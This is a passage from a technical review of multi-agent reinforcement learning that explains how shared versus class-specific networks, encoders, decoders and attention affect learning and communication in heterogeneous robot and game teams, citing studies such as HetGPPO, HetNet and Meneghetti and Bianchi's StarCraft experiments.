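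With two agents and no indicator, a shared policy must give both agents the same probability α of choosing the first action. Tessera and colleagues showed that each agent's expected reward is then 0.75 − (α − 0.5)², which is at most 0.75, while agents with different policies can earn 1. The indicator removes this limit, but in training the two agents averaged only 0.64, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by choosing between the actions with equal probability. Agents with separate networks averaged 0.88.

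The gradients help explain this. Their cosine similarity was negative in the shared network with an indicator. When Tessera and colleagues removed the observation and left only the indicator, the similarity rose to almost zero and the agents earned higher rewards at every team size. This is probably because each entry of the indicator has its own input weights, while all agents use the same weights to process the observation. In a version of the game without previous rounds to observe, the shared network with an indicator stayed close to the best possible reward even in large teams.

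Most tasks need observations, so removing them is not a general solution. Tessera and colleagues' method, HyperMARL, instead uses a second network to compute each agent's policy weights from its indicator, so the observation passes through weights made for that agent. Feeding the observation into this second network as well lowered performance in both tasks where they tried it. Four agents had to collect different pieces of food in one task, and 17 agents each controlled part of a simulated human body in the other. In the food task, an ordinary shared network still performed worse than HyperMARL when enlarged to the same size.

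The conflict sometimes has little effect. In a navigation task that rewarded agents at every step for getting closer to their goals, shared networks performed about as well as separate ones in teams of two and four, even when every agent had a different goal. HyperMARL did better only with eight agents. These experiments tested actions rather than messages, and all the agents had the same kinds of action. The same interference should affect a shared message encoder, since training also adjusts its weights by adding up gradients, but Tessera and colleagues did not test this.

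*GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that shared networks contain "futile neurons", whose updates cancel out because agents pull them in opposite directions, as happens to the weight w in the example. *HPS* separates each update into a change in the direction of a weight vector and a change in its length. The changes in direction were largely consistent across agents, while the changes in length differed, which suggests that much of what a shared network learns is useful to all of them.

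A shared network can also learn slowly when its gradients don't conflict. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied a single agent whose task has several phases. If the gradients of M phases have equal length and are at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√M with each of them. With four phases, the similarity is 0.5, and the average step still helps in every phase, but each phase's gradient has only a quarter of the weight, so each phase improves more slowly. The measured similarities closely followed 1/√M, so averaging weakened each phase's update but did not cancel it.

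Sharing a policy can cause problems even among identical agents that do not send messages. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) reports that cooperation among 900 such agents collapsed when they explored more, and that splitting them into ten random groups with separate networks made cooperation more stable.

### More types of agent

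If agents of different types interfere with one another, a shared network should do worse as the number of types grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simple task. Each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour, but cannot see any agent's colour, including its own. An agent with its own network can learn from its rewards to always head for the same colour. A shared network has to work out each agent's colour from that agent's indicator.

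In a harder version, each colour group also has a different observation space, as if the groups carried different sensors. The table shows each team's highest total return, averaged over several training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Agents | Colours | Observation spaces | Separate networks | Shared network with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | same | −190 | −221 |
| 30 | 3 | same | −385 | −444 |
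| 30 | 5 | same | −401 | −547 |
| 15 | 3 | different | −188 | −293 |
| 30 | 5 | different | −398 | −948 |

Both the number of types and the differences in observation hurt the shared network. In the team of 30 agents with five colours, it scored 146 points lower than separate networks when the agents had the same observation space and 550 points lower when their observation spaces differed. The separate networks performed almost equally well in both cases, so the differing observation spaces were not much harder to learn from in themselves.

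Enlarging a shared network does not always let it learn several behaviours. Christianos and colleagues trained ten agents on the harder version with one to eight colours. The shared network had about 18,000 weights, and its results got much worse with as few as three colours. To check whether the network was too small, they enlarged it in proportion to the number of colours, up to eight times its original size, but it still failed to learn the task properly. They concluded that the agents were interfering with one another's learning. However, they did not measure the gradients, so thinly spread updates could also explain part of the decline.

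One method gives each group of similar agents a shared network. To find the groups, it has all agents take random actions and learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. It then groups agents that respond in similar ways. The groups matched the agents' true types in all the tasks. In a test with nine agents of three types, using too many groups made little difference, but using too few lowered the team's returns.

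### Shared policies that infer roles

None of the agents in these experiments on gradients and types sent messages. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bettini, Shankar and Prorok studied robots that do communicate. They compared a shared network, GPPO, with HetGPPO, which has the same structure but gives every robot its own weights. In both, robot i combines what it knows with what it receives from its neighbours j:

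hᵢ = ψᵢ(zᵢ) + Σⱼ φᵢ(zⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

Here z is a robot's encoded observation, and eᵢⱼ contains the relative position and velocity of the two robots. The network ψᵢ processes the robot's own information, φᵢ processes its neighbours' messages, and further layers turn hᵢ into an action. In GPPO, ψ and φ are the same for all robots.

GPPO does not use an agent indicator, so its robots can take on different roles only if their observations distinguish them. When two robots carry a package, for example, the one further from the goal can learn to behave as the rear carrier. Bettini and colleagues call this inferred behavioural typing, and their experiments show when it works and how easily it fails.

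Two robots, one heavier than the other, can move along a line. The team's reward increases with the speed of the faster robot and decreases with the energy both use. The heavy robot should therefore stay still while the light one moves as fast as it can. The robots exchange their positions and velocities but do not observe their masses.

HetGPPO learned this solution directly. Surprisingly, GPPO also behaved optimally after the start. At rest, both robots have the same velocity, so the shared policy makes both push equally hard, but the same force accelerates the light robot more. Their observed velocities then differ, and the shared policy uses this difference in place of an indicator. It can treat the faster robot as the light one and stop the other.

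This works only if the robots can tell which of them is faster. When Bettini and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.3 to the observations, the heavy robot sometimes appeared faster and began to move. The errors did not affect HetGPPO because its two policies did not depend on the observations.

Two identical robots start at opposite ends of a corridor, and each has to reach the other end. The corridor is wide enough for only one robot, so one must wait in one of the two recesses in the middle while the other passes. HetGPPO learned to solve the task in 20 training iterations (4,000 episodes), while GPPO needed about 300 (about 60,000 episodes). GPPO had to learn a rule that used the robots' relative positions and velocities to decide which robot waits, whereas HetGPPO could give the waiting role permanently to one robot.

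Bettini and colleagues then tested the trained policies from both tasks at 50 levels of observation noise between 0 and 2, running each policy 100 times per level. As the noise increased, GPPO's performance fell quickly in the task with two masses, and it stopped working almost immediately in the corridor task. HetGPPO tolerated more noise and still completed the corridor task about 20% of the time at high noise levels.

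In one task, a large robot and a small robot connected by a rigid bar must cross a wall that has a large gap and a small gap. The positions and order of the gaps vary. Each robot observes its velocity and its position relative to the gaps and the goal. None of these observations depends on the robot's size, so a shared policy has no input showing which robot should use the large gap. HetGPPO learned to send each robot through the correct gap, while the robots with a shared policy never crossed the wall.

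This is the clearest failure in the study, but it provides little evidence about shared networks with an indicator. GPPO lacked the information it needed, just as the encoder f in the example could not distinguish A from B. An indicator would have supplied that information, although the results of Christianos and colleagues suggest that the shared network might still have learned more slowly.

In a related task, two identical robots carry a bar with an off-centre weight through a single gap. The weight affects how the robots move, so their velocities indicate which end is heavier. Both HetGPPO and GPPO solved the task without noise. Bettini and colleagues then trained them at several noise levels, with five runs per level. At a noise level of 0.2, HetGPPO still succeeded in more than 80% of episodes, and GPPO in less than 40%.

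The corridor policies also ran on two wheeled ground robots. In simulation, the shared policy and the separate policies both completed all ten runs within 15 seconds. On the real robots, the separate policies did just as well, but the shared policy finished only 5 of its 10 runs within 60 seconds. Near the recesses, the shared policy used the robots' velocities to determine whether they were moving towards or away from the middle. Real velocity estimates are noisy, so the robots repeatedly switched roles, each giving way and then moving forward again. The shared policy had no memory, and a recurrent network might have kept the roles more stable.

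These results apply to shared communicating policies as a whole and don't isolate the effect of sharing a message code. HetGPPO gives each robot its own weights for encoding observations, reading messages and choosing actions, so the experiments cannot show which of the three made the difference. In the corridor, the robots probably decoded each other's positions well enough but failed to settle which should wait. Testing the message code itself would require separate encoders and decoders with shared action layers, or the reverse.

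### The cost of separate networks

Giving every agent its own network avoids conflicting gradients, but every receiver must learn every sender's code. Foerster and colleagues took the failure of separate RIAL networks in the prisoner riddle as a sign of how difficult this is. The difficulty can grow quickly with team size. In the game that rewards agents for choosing the same action, Tessera and colleagues report that separate networks earned average rewards of 0.83 with two agents, 0.32 with four, 0.14 with eight and 0.07 with 16. An agent that agrees with nobody still earns 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 in the three larger teams, so agents in those teams had barely learned to agree. Shared networks without an indicator scored 1.00 at every team size.

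Senders face a similar problem when their receiver gets only the average of their messages, because their codes must fit together. The average can be right even if the senders don't share a common code. In the example, weights of 3 for A and 1 for B also give the right result, since (3x − x)/2 = x. But if B stops sending, the receiver gets 3x, and if A stops, it gets −x. Training would have to include rounds with missing messages to rule out such solutions.

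Separate networks also lack the symmetry of a shared network like CommNet. As Bettini and colleagues acknowledge, HetGPPO has to learn the right response to each arrangement of the same observations separately, which can make it generalise less well and need more training data. Ten observations can be distributed among ten agents in more than 3.6 million ways. A network will not need to see all of them, but its structure does not make it treat any two as equivalent. When identical behaviour was best, HetGPPO learned the same policy as GPPO, but somewhat less efficiently.

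Training needs the most data when rewards are rare. Christianos and colleagues used a simulated warehouse in which each robot sees a 3×3 patch and earns a reward only for delivering a requested shelf of its own colour. The two groups of robots also have different actions. The table shows the highest total returns.

| Robots | Separate networks | Shared network with indicator | One network per group |
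|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 21.3 | 32.3 |

With 8 or 16 robots, separate networks learned almost nothing, probably because each robot seldom earned a reward to learn from. A shared network learns from every robot's deliveries, and this benefit outweighed the interference between groups, although its results varied widely from run to run. Networks shared only within a group had the highest average results in all three teams. They also trained faster than separate networks. In the landmark task, they took little more than half as long with 30 agents, and with 200 agents Christianos and colleagues could not train separate networks at all.

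## Separate encoders and decoders for each class

Agents of the same class can share weights while agents of different classes use separate ones. Ten scouts then still learn from one another's experience, but their updates no longer interfere with what the capturers learn. This is a compromise between sharing one network across the whole team and giving each robot its own. The HetGPPO system of Bettini and colleagues does the latter. Designs differ in which parts of the network they separate by class.

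### One matrix for each edge type

Meneghetti and Bianchi separate only the step in which agents exchange messages. They represent the team as a graph whose nodes are agents, each labelled with its class. An arrow from one agent to another means that the first can send messages to the second. Each arrow is labelled with its edge type, the ordered pair of the sender's and receiver's classes. A team with |C| classes has |C|² edge types, so a team of scouts and capturers has four: scout to scout, scout to capturer, capturer to scout and capturer to capturer.

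The environment determines which arrows are in the graph, and these can change between steps, for instance when agents move out of range. Because arrows have a direction, the graph can include a robot that sends messages but cannot receive them. NerveNet, an older network, also used separate weights for each pair of types, but its "agents" were the joints of a simulated creature, so its graph never changed.

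The messages pass through a relational graph convolution, a layer that Schlichtkrull and colleagues devised in 2018 for graphs with several kinds of link:

vᵢ′ = σ(W₀vᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣvⱼ)

vᵢ is agent i's vector before the exchange, and vᵢ′ is the vector afterwards. The outer sum runs over the edge types r, and the inner sum over the agents j that send to agent i along edges of that type. Each edge type has its own matrix Wᵣ, and W₀ processes the agent's own vector. The constant cᵢᵣ is commonly the number of senders along edges of type r. With a single class, this is the same calculation as in CommNet.

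Separate matrices solve the problem of the two sensors with opposite signs. If the receiver's matrix is 1 for messages from A and −1 for messages from B, each type contributes x, and the receiver gets 2x before the non-linear step. The number of senders of each type doesn't matter as long as both types are present, because the layer averages within each edge type before adding the results. Three senders like A and one like B also give 2x, whereas a plain average would give x/2. Errors in reading A's messages also lead to changes only in A's matrix, so the two types no longer cause opposing updates to the same weight.

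The result is still ambiguous when one type of sender is missing. If all senders like B stop sending, the receiver gets x instead of 2x. A result of 0.8 could then mean either that both types reported a target at 0.4 or that only one type reported a target at 0.8.

Either the sender or the receiver can multiply by Wᵣ. If the sender does, it must transmit a different vector to each class of receiver. Otherwise, it can broadcast v once, and each receiver applies the matrix for the sender's class. Both methods give the same result in a simulator, but on a real radio they differ in how much data the sender transmits and in what the receiver must know about the sender.

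### Building the matrices from shared parts

The number of matrices grows with the square of the number of classes. Meneghetti and Bianchi tested teams with up to three classes, which have nine edge types. Their layers work with vectors of 96 numbers, so one matrix has 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights and nine have 82,944. To save weights, they build all the matrices in a layer from two bases, V₁ and V₂:

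Wᵣ = aᵣ₁V₁ + aᵣ₂V₂

Each edge type has only two weights of its own, the coefficients aᵣ₁ and aᵣ₂. The nine matrices therefore need 2 × 9,216 + 9 × 2 = 18,450 weights, less than a quarter as many as nine separate matrices would. For the two opposite sensors, one basis matrix would be enough, with coefficients of 1 and −1.

The bases also help rare edge types, because gradients from messages of every type update V₁ and V₂. But this shared training brings back some of the interference that separate matrices were supposed to prevent. Using only two bases also limits which matrices can be formed. Suppose a sender's vector holds three unrelated facts, and three classes of receiver each need a different one in the same entry of their own vector. This requires three linearly independent matrices, and mixtures of two bases can provide at most two.

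All classes share the rest of this network, which consists of the observation encoder, the matrix W₀ for their own vectors and the action network, with padding and masking to fit. The encoder is a single layer of 96 units that apply tanh, a function that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The matrices after the encoder can reinterpret its output but can't restore information it has lost. For example, one class may use an input entry for a distance between 0 and 100 and another for a probability between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1, tanh turns a probability of 1 into 0.76, but it turns distances of 50 and 100 into practically the same number. Training would have to set aside some units with much smaller weights for the distances.

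### HetNet from observation to action

HetNet, by Seraj and colleagues, separates almost every part of the network by class. In the 2021 version, agents sent real numbers, and each edge type had its own matrix. The 2022 version introduced messages made of bits, with an encoder and a decoder for each class. The extended version, published in a journal in 2024 and reposted with updates in 2026, kept this channel but changed the inputs and the training method.

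| Part of the network | Meneghetti and Bianchi | HetNet, 2021 | HetNet, 2022 and extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing observations | shared, with padding | one module per class | one module per class |
| Processing the agent's own vector | one shared matrix | one matrix per class | one matrix per class |
| Writing and reading messages | one matrix per edge type | one matrix per edge type | one encoder and one decoder per class |
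| Format of messages | real numbers | real numbers | bits |
| Weighting messages | by number of senders | attention within each edge type | attention within each edge type |
| Choosing actions | shared, with masking | one output layer per class | one output layer per class |

In the two later versions, a message goes through these stages at each time step:

1. Each agent processes its inputs with modules made for its class. One module handles its state, such as its position, and another handles its observation. Each ends in a recurrent network that provides memory. The agent joins the two results into one vector, h. A capturer has no observation module, so its input needs no padding.
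2. The sender multiplies h by its class's encoder, a matrix that produces n numbers for a channel of n bits.
3. A step that is the same for all classes turns these numbers into bits.
4. The receiver multiplies the bits by its own class's decoder.
5. The receiver weights the decoded messages by attention and adds them to its own transformed vector.
6. The agents can repeat the exchange in further layers. The last layer produces one score per action, five for a scout and six for a capturer, and the network turns the scores into probabilities.

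For a receiver j of class i and a sender k of class l, stages 2 to 5 follow two formulas:

mⱼₖ = Dᵢ · bits(Eₗhₖ)

hⱼ′ = σ(ωᵢhⱼ + Σₗ Σₖ αⱼₖmⱼₖ)

E stands for the encoders, D for the decoders and ω for the matrices that transform an agent's own vector. The sums cover all senders within range, class by class. The attention weights α sum to 1 within each edge type rather than across all senders. In a team of two scouts and one capturer, each scout therefore gives a weight of 1 to the other scout and a weight of 1 to the capturer, whatever they send. A scout can ignore a useless message from the capturer only if the encoder or decoder makes that message small.

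### Training through bits

An encoder that sends bits is hard to train because bits change in jumps. If the encoder's output a becomes 1 when it is positive and 0 otherwise, a small change in a almost never changes the bit. The gradient is then zero, so it gives no indication of how to change the encoder to reduce the receiver's error.

HetNet uses Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in 2016. The method makes a random choice between options and then replaces it with a smooth approximation. In its general form, it adds a random number to the score of each option. A bit has only two options, so only the difference between the two random numbers matters, and the formula becomes

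y = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + g)/τ)), where g = ln u − ln(1 − u)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The sum a + g is positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so an encoder output of 2 produces a 1 about 88% of the time.

The temperature controls how close y comes to 0 or 1. Suppose a is 2. If u is 0.5, then g is 0, and y is 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. If u is 0.1, then g is −2.2, and y is 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1.

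The gradient of y with respect to a is y(1 − y)/τ, which in the first case is about 0.1 at a temperature of 1 but practically zero at 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the messages closer to bits but the gradients less useful. A common compromise is to send the rounded bit and use the smooth y only to compute the gradient. The noise in DIAL serves the same purpose.

### One message from a scout to a capturer

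A code written by hand can show how these parts work together in the small Predator-Capture-Prey game. The columns and rows of the 5×5 grid are numbered 0 to 4. One scout stands on the target in column 4, row 1, and the capturer is in column 2, row 1.

The scout needs seven bits. The first reports whether it has found the target, the next three give the column and the last three give the row. It sends 1, 100 and 001, which means that it has found the target and that the column is 4 and the row is 1. The other scout has found nothing, so it sends 0 and the coordinates of the grid's middle cell, column 2 and row 2, a sensible place for the capturer to wait.

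The capturer's decoder multiplies the three column bits by 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results to recover the column, and does the same for the row. Suppose the attention scores are 4 for the scout that has found the target and 0 for the other. The weights are then e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.98 and 1/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.02. The combined messages give a column of 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.96 and a row of 1.02.

In the last layer, the decoder can turn messages directly into action scores. The score for moving right is the received column minus the capturer's own column, which comes from its own vector. Without the non-linear step, the scores are:

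| Action | Rule | At the start | On the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | received column − own column | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Left | own column − received column | −1.96 | 0.04 |
| To a higher row | received row − own row | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| To a lower row | own row − received row | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capture | half of the "found" bit | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The capturer moves right twice and then captures. If training multiplies all the scores by 10, the capturer will choose to capture about 96% of the time once it is on the target.

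This code depends on attention, because with equal weights the received column would be 3 and the capturer would head for the wrong cell. The scout's decoder can use the same seven bits differently. The "found" bit doesn't help a scout choose among its five actions, but the column and row can help it join its teammate. HetNet's trained code may not resemble this one, but the example shows that a single layer with separate decoders is enough for the task.

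### What the encoder can know about the receiver

In Seraj and colleagues' equation, the encoder Eₗ depends only on the sender's class, and the decoder Dᵢ depends only on the receiver's. The path from sender to receiver therefore depends on both classes, but a scout sends the same bits to another scout as to a capturer. The equation doesn't support their statement that the encoders take account of the classes of both the sender and the receiver.

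With ten classes, this takes ten encoders and ten decoders, while a separate matrix for each edge type would take 100 matrices. It also encourages a common language, because a capturer uses the same decoder for messages from every class, and the senders have to learn codes that work with it. With one matrix per edge type, each pair of classes can use its own code. In the example with two opposite sensors, the encoders would have to learn weights of opposite sign, so that both messages already mean x when they arrive.

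The drawback appears when receivers need different information, like the ground vehicle that needs x and the drone that needs y. If the message has room for only one number, HetNet's encoder must still compromise between them, because both receivers get the same output. An encoder for each edge type could send each receiver the number it needs, but the two transmissions together would carry as much data as a single broadcast of both numbers. Having an encoder for each edge type matters most when a sender can address one class at a time, or when receivers can take in less data than the sender can transmit.

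### How the receiver weights a message

HetNet's attention weights raise a second problem. For a receiver j of class i and a sender k of class l, the formula is

αⱼₖ = softmaxₖ(φ(aᵀ[ωᵢhⱼ ‖ ωᵢₗhₖ]))

The symbol ‖ means joining two vectors end to end. The learned vector a turns the result into a single score, and φ shrinks negative scores without changing positive ones. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, as in TarMAC. Each edge type has its own matrix ωᵢₗ. Seraj and colleagues define "i2l" as "from class i to class l", although in their formulas the message travels from l to i. This mismatch is harmless as long as each ordered pair of classes has its own matrix.

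More importantly, the formula for the weights uses hₖ, the sender's full vector of real numbers, while the receiver is supposed to get only bits. In the 2021 version, the agents sent ωᵢₗhₖ, so the receiver had everything needed to compute the weights. The later versions changed the message but kept the formula. Neither the 2022 paper nor the extended one explains how the receiver obtains hₖ.

There are at least two ways to make the design consistent. The first follows from splitting a into two parts, one for each of the joined vectors:

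aᵀ[ωᵢhⱼ ‖ ωᵢₗhₖ] = a₁ᵀωᵢhⱼ + a₂ᵀωᵢₗhₖ = pⱼ + qₖ

The sender can compute qₖ and transmit this one number with the bits instead of the whole vector. However, most layers of this type run several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each needs its own q. The 2021 network had four heads. At 32 bits per number, their q values add 128 bits to each exchange, more than the 16, 32 or 64 bits in the messages Seraj and colleagues tested. How much bandwidth HetNet saves therefore depends on how it computes the attention weights.

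The receiver can also compute the weights from the decoded message mⱼₖ instead of ωᵢₗhₖ, which requires no extra data. In the hand-written code, an attention score of four times the "found" bit gives the scores of 4 and 0 used above. With this method, the weights can depend only on the message bits, so the encoder must reserve some of those bits to signal importance.

The split into pⱼ and qₖ also limits what attention can do here. Since φ never reverses the order of two scores, the scout with the largest q gets the largest weight from every capturer. Suppose there were two targets, each found by a different scout, with one capturer near each target. In a single head, both capturers would give more weight to the same scout, even though one of them should go to the other target. Additional heads and further exchanges can help. TarMAC avoids this by multiplying the receiver's query by the sender's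 signature, so different receivers can rank the same senders differently.

### Training each class

All members of a class train the same policy weights, θᵢ. In the 2022 version, Seraj and colleagues update them with a policy gradient:

∇J(θᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₜ ∇log πᵢ(aⱼₜ | oⱼₜ, mⱼₜ) · (Gⱼₜ − b(t))

The sums run over the agents j of class i and the time steps t. G is the discounted reward the agent collects from step t until the end of the episode, and b is the critic's estimate of it. If the critic's estimate is −0.40 and the agent collects −0.15, the difference is +0.25, and the update makes the chosen action more likely.

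Although the notation treats each class separately, messages connect the classes. The scouts' encoder has to learn what capturers need to know, so the gradient of the capturers' objective must reach it through the message bits, which Gumbel-Softmax makes possible. The scouts' encoder then learns from the errors of both scouts and capturers. Separate weights keep senders of different classes from updating the same encoder, but an encoder can still get conflicting gradients from receivers of different classes.

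The extended version uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how far each update can change a policy. PPO computes the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, a successful action that had a probability of 0.30 gains nothing more from being raised above 0.36. HetNet averages this quantity over the members of each class separately and adds a bonus for policies that keep exploring. Seraj and colleagues made the change because the 2022 method scaled poorly. In the large game, it took too long to train at all.

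### Which critic to use

In 2022, Seraj and colleagues gave the critic its own point in the graph, which receives data from every agent, along with facts such as the size of the grid and the current time step. It sends nothing back to the agents, so removing it after training does not affect their actions. They compared three critics built on this point:

- A centralised critic gives one estimate for the whole team and learns from the average return of all agents.
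- A per-class critic gives one estimate for each class and learns from the average return of that class.
- A per-agent critic also looks at each agent's own vector and learns from that agent's return.

The per-class and per-agent critics shortened the average game from 10.01 to 9.81 steps. This gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.36 steps in the main results for the same game. Seraj and colleagues attribute the improvement to the use of separate rewards for agents and classes. If all agents receive the same reward, the average return of each class equals that of the team, so a per-class critic has nothing extra to learn.

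The extended version uses one reward for the team and one centralised critic. Its basic measure of success is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the critic's estimate before a step and V(s′) is its estimate after. Suppose a scout finds the target and the estimate rises from −0.50 to −0.20. With a penalty of −0.05 for the step and no discounting, δ is +0.25. The same value applies to all three agents, so the capturer also becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. This accidental credit averages out over many games, but more slowly in larger teams. Separate weights for each class do not solve the problem, because it comes from the shared reward.

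### Moving to larger grids and teams

HetNet's message weights do not depend on the number of agents. An extra scout uses the existing scout encoder and adds another term to the sums. In the earlier versions, the input was the obstacle to reusing a trained network, because the list of numbers describing an agent's position grew with the size of the grid.

The newer version represents positions as small maps. For a capturer in a 5×5 game, the map has 25 cells, with a 1 in the capturer's cell and zeros elsewhere. The maps of a scout's surroundings have a separate layer for each class of agent. A convolutional network passes the same small filters over every part of a map, so a larger map needs no additional weights. A pooling step then divides the result into a fixed number of regions and averages each one, so the output has the same length for every grid size.

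Averaging can lose detail. If the pooling step produced 5×5 regions, each would cover 4 cells of a 10×10 map and 16 cells of a 20×20 map. Without the filters, a single 1 would become 0.25 on the smaller map and about 0.06 on the larger one, and its exact position within the region would disappear. The filters can preserve some of this information, but a network trained on a small grid still receives inputs on a large grid unlike those it was trained on.

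Seraj and colleagues therefore continue training after each transfer. They first trained HetNet on the small game, where they let the scouts see a 3×3 patch to match the observations in the medium game. They then moved the weights to the medium game, where the transferred network needed about 3 million training samples to finish in fewer than 20 steps, compared with about 15 million for a network trained from scratch. They also moved a network from the medium game to the large one. All three games have the same two classes, so these results test transfer to more agents and larger spaces but don't test transfer to new kinds of agent.

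### Deciding who belongs to a class

All these designs need a class label for every agent before training begins. The labels are obvious for scouts and capturers, but less so for the two sensors with opposite signs. Both sensors return one number between −1 and 1, and the agents that carry them can have identical states and actions. Seraj and colleagues put agents with similar state, action and observation spaces in the same class. By that rule, A and B would share an encoder, and their messages would cancel out again. The formal model gives each class its own observation function, which would put A and B in different classes, but only if the designers know that the functions differ.

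Meneghetti and Bianchi use a stricter rule, under which agents are alike only if they can also share a policy without affecting the outcome. This rule would separate A from B, but it is hard to check before the agents have learned anything.

The third option is to measure the differences during training. Hu and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They collect data from the agents' training games and shuffle it. This concentrates on situations that occur in the task.
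2. They train a neural network to predict an outcome from a situation and an agent's number, for example what that agent will observe in a given state. The network first turns the situation and the number into a probability distribution over a short internal code, and then predicts the outcome from the code. If the true function is known, the network can learn to reconstruct its outputs instead.
3. For the same situation, they compare the distributions for two agents and average the distance over many situations.

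They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a common version is

W = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²)

If the curves have the same width and their means are 0.2 and 1.4, the distance is 1.2. Two agents that respond in the same way should get similar codes and a distance near zero.

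Hu and colleagues can also combine several functions into one overall distance. In their landmark game, this distance was much smaller within a group than between groups, and it grew as they added more types of difference between the groups.

Hu and colleagues' method, HetDPS, uses such distances to decide which agents should share weights, and it revises the decision during training. They report that it adapts better than other sharing methods and has fewer settings to adjust for each task. Christianos and colleagues instead group agents by measuring their responses to random actions before the main training starts. Random play may never reach situations where a difference matters. For example, a random capturer seldom tries to capture while standing on the target, so a short trial could miss the one action that sets it apart.

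The same distances could supply the class labels for HetNet. But if agents were regrouped during training, an agent that moved to another group would start using that group's encoder, and its teammates might misread its messages until they adjusted. The disruption should be smaller if the same decoders process every group's messages, as HetNet's equations require, because the groups' codes should already be similar.

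### Describing what a robot can do

The usual class labels, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), distinguish classes of robots but don't describe how they differ, since every pair of labels is equally far apart. A shared network can instead receive a description of each robot's capabilities, such as its top speed, sensor range and whether it can capture a target. The encoder then computes a message from an observation o and a description c. Robots can also send their descriptions to one another, which gives receivers information about what each sender can see and do.

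A description may allow a network to control robots that were not in training. If the network has learned to handle sensor ranges of one cell and three cells, it may respond sensibly to a range of two, which lies between them. A new class label doesn't help the network in this way, because the input weights for that label have never been trained.

Whether this works depends on how varied the training robots are. Suppose a sensor returns o = cx, and the description gives c. If the network trained with two robots, one with c = 1 and one with c = −1, it could have learned to send either c·o or o/c, since both equal x for these robots. For a new robot with c = 2, the sensor returns 2x, so c·o gives 4x and o/c gives the correct value, x. Both rules fit the training data equally well. If the training team had also included a robot with c = 0.5, only o/c would have equalled x for every robot.

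The description must also include the difference that matters, and it cannot replace missing parts of the network, such as an input module for a new kind of sensor or an output for a new action. Descriptions therefore work better for robots that differ in degree, such as faster and slower vehicles, than for robots with different kinds of equipment.

### Adding a new class

Adding a class requires new weights in every design with separate parts for each class. In Meneghetti and Bianchi's network, going from two classes to three raises the number of edge types from four to nine. The existing agents need matrices to process messages from the new class, which needs its own matrices to process messages from all three classes. If the new matrices use the existing bases, they add only ten coefficients per layer.

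Adding a new class to HetNet requires input modules, an encoder, a decoder and an output layer for that class, as well as attention matrices for the five new edge types. The existing encoders and decoders could remain unchanged, because the new class could learn to send messages that the existing decoders can decode, though Seraj and colleagues did not test this. The new agents would still have to train alongside copies of the old ones, because an encoder learns only from the errors of the agents that receive its messages.

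## Whether messages help or hurt mixed teams in experiments

Seraj and colleagues built HetNet to solve a problem that they describe in strong terms. If a network ignores the differences between agents, they argue, messages become less helpful and can even make a team perform worse. Such statements can mean three things, which need different evidence:

1. Shared messaging helps a mixed team less than class-specific messaging does.
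2. Shared messaging does not help a mixed team at all.
3. Shared messaging is worse for a mixed team than silence.

Comparing HetNet with a shared network such as CommNet can support only the first claim. Suppose a HetNet team finishes a game in 10 steps and a CommNet team in 12. The CommNet agents' messages help a great deal if the agents would need 20 steps without them, but do harm if they would need only 9. Distinguishing these cases requires a no-communication baseline, in which the same agents train with the channel removed.

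The baseline should match the original in everything except the messages. Deleting the message layers also makes the network smaller, which may itself affect learning. Keeping the layers and feeding them zeros is one way to avoid this.

### StarCraft with and without messages

In their StarCraft experiments, Meneghetti and Bianchi compared three networks: one with a matrix for each edge type, one with attention layers that use the same weights for all classes, and a baseline without messages. They trained each network in two ways, one in which every agent learned its own estimated return and one, called value decomposition (VDN), in which the agents' estimates add up to an estimate for the team.

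They trained each of the six resulting methods five times on each of five maps, for 1 million steps per run. They tested the agents in 32 battles every 10,000 steps.

| Map | Classes in the team | Result after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | no significant differences |
| 3s5z | 2 | few wins for any method |
| 1c3s5z | 3 | edge-type matrices best, attention worst |
| MMM | 3 | similar final results |
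| MMM2 | 3 | similar win rates |

The result on 1c3s5z directly supports the third claim, because the agents with attention did worse than those without messages. But it comes from one map, and the teams on MMM and MMM2 have just as many classes. Meneghetti and Bianchi also found signs of harm on 3s5z, where the agents with attention defeated fewer enemies. Their statistical test used the last five evaluations of each method. Successive evaluations of one network tend to be similar, so a test that treats them as separate observations will overstate how certain the differences are.

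The experiment also does not isolate the effect of class-specific weights. The attention network weights messages by their content, while the other network averages them within each edge type. A better control would be that other network with the same label on every edge, which would remove only the separation by class.

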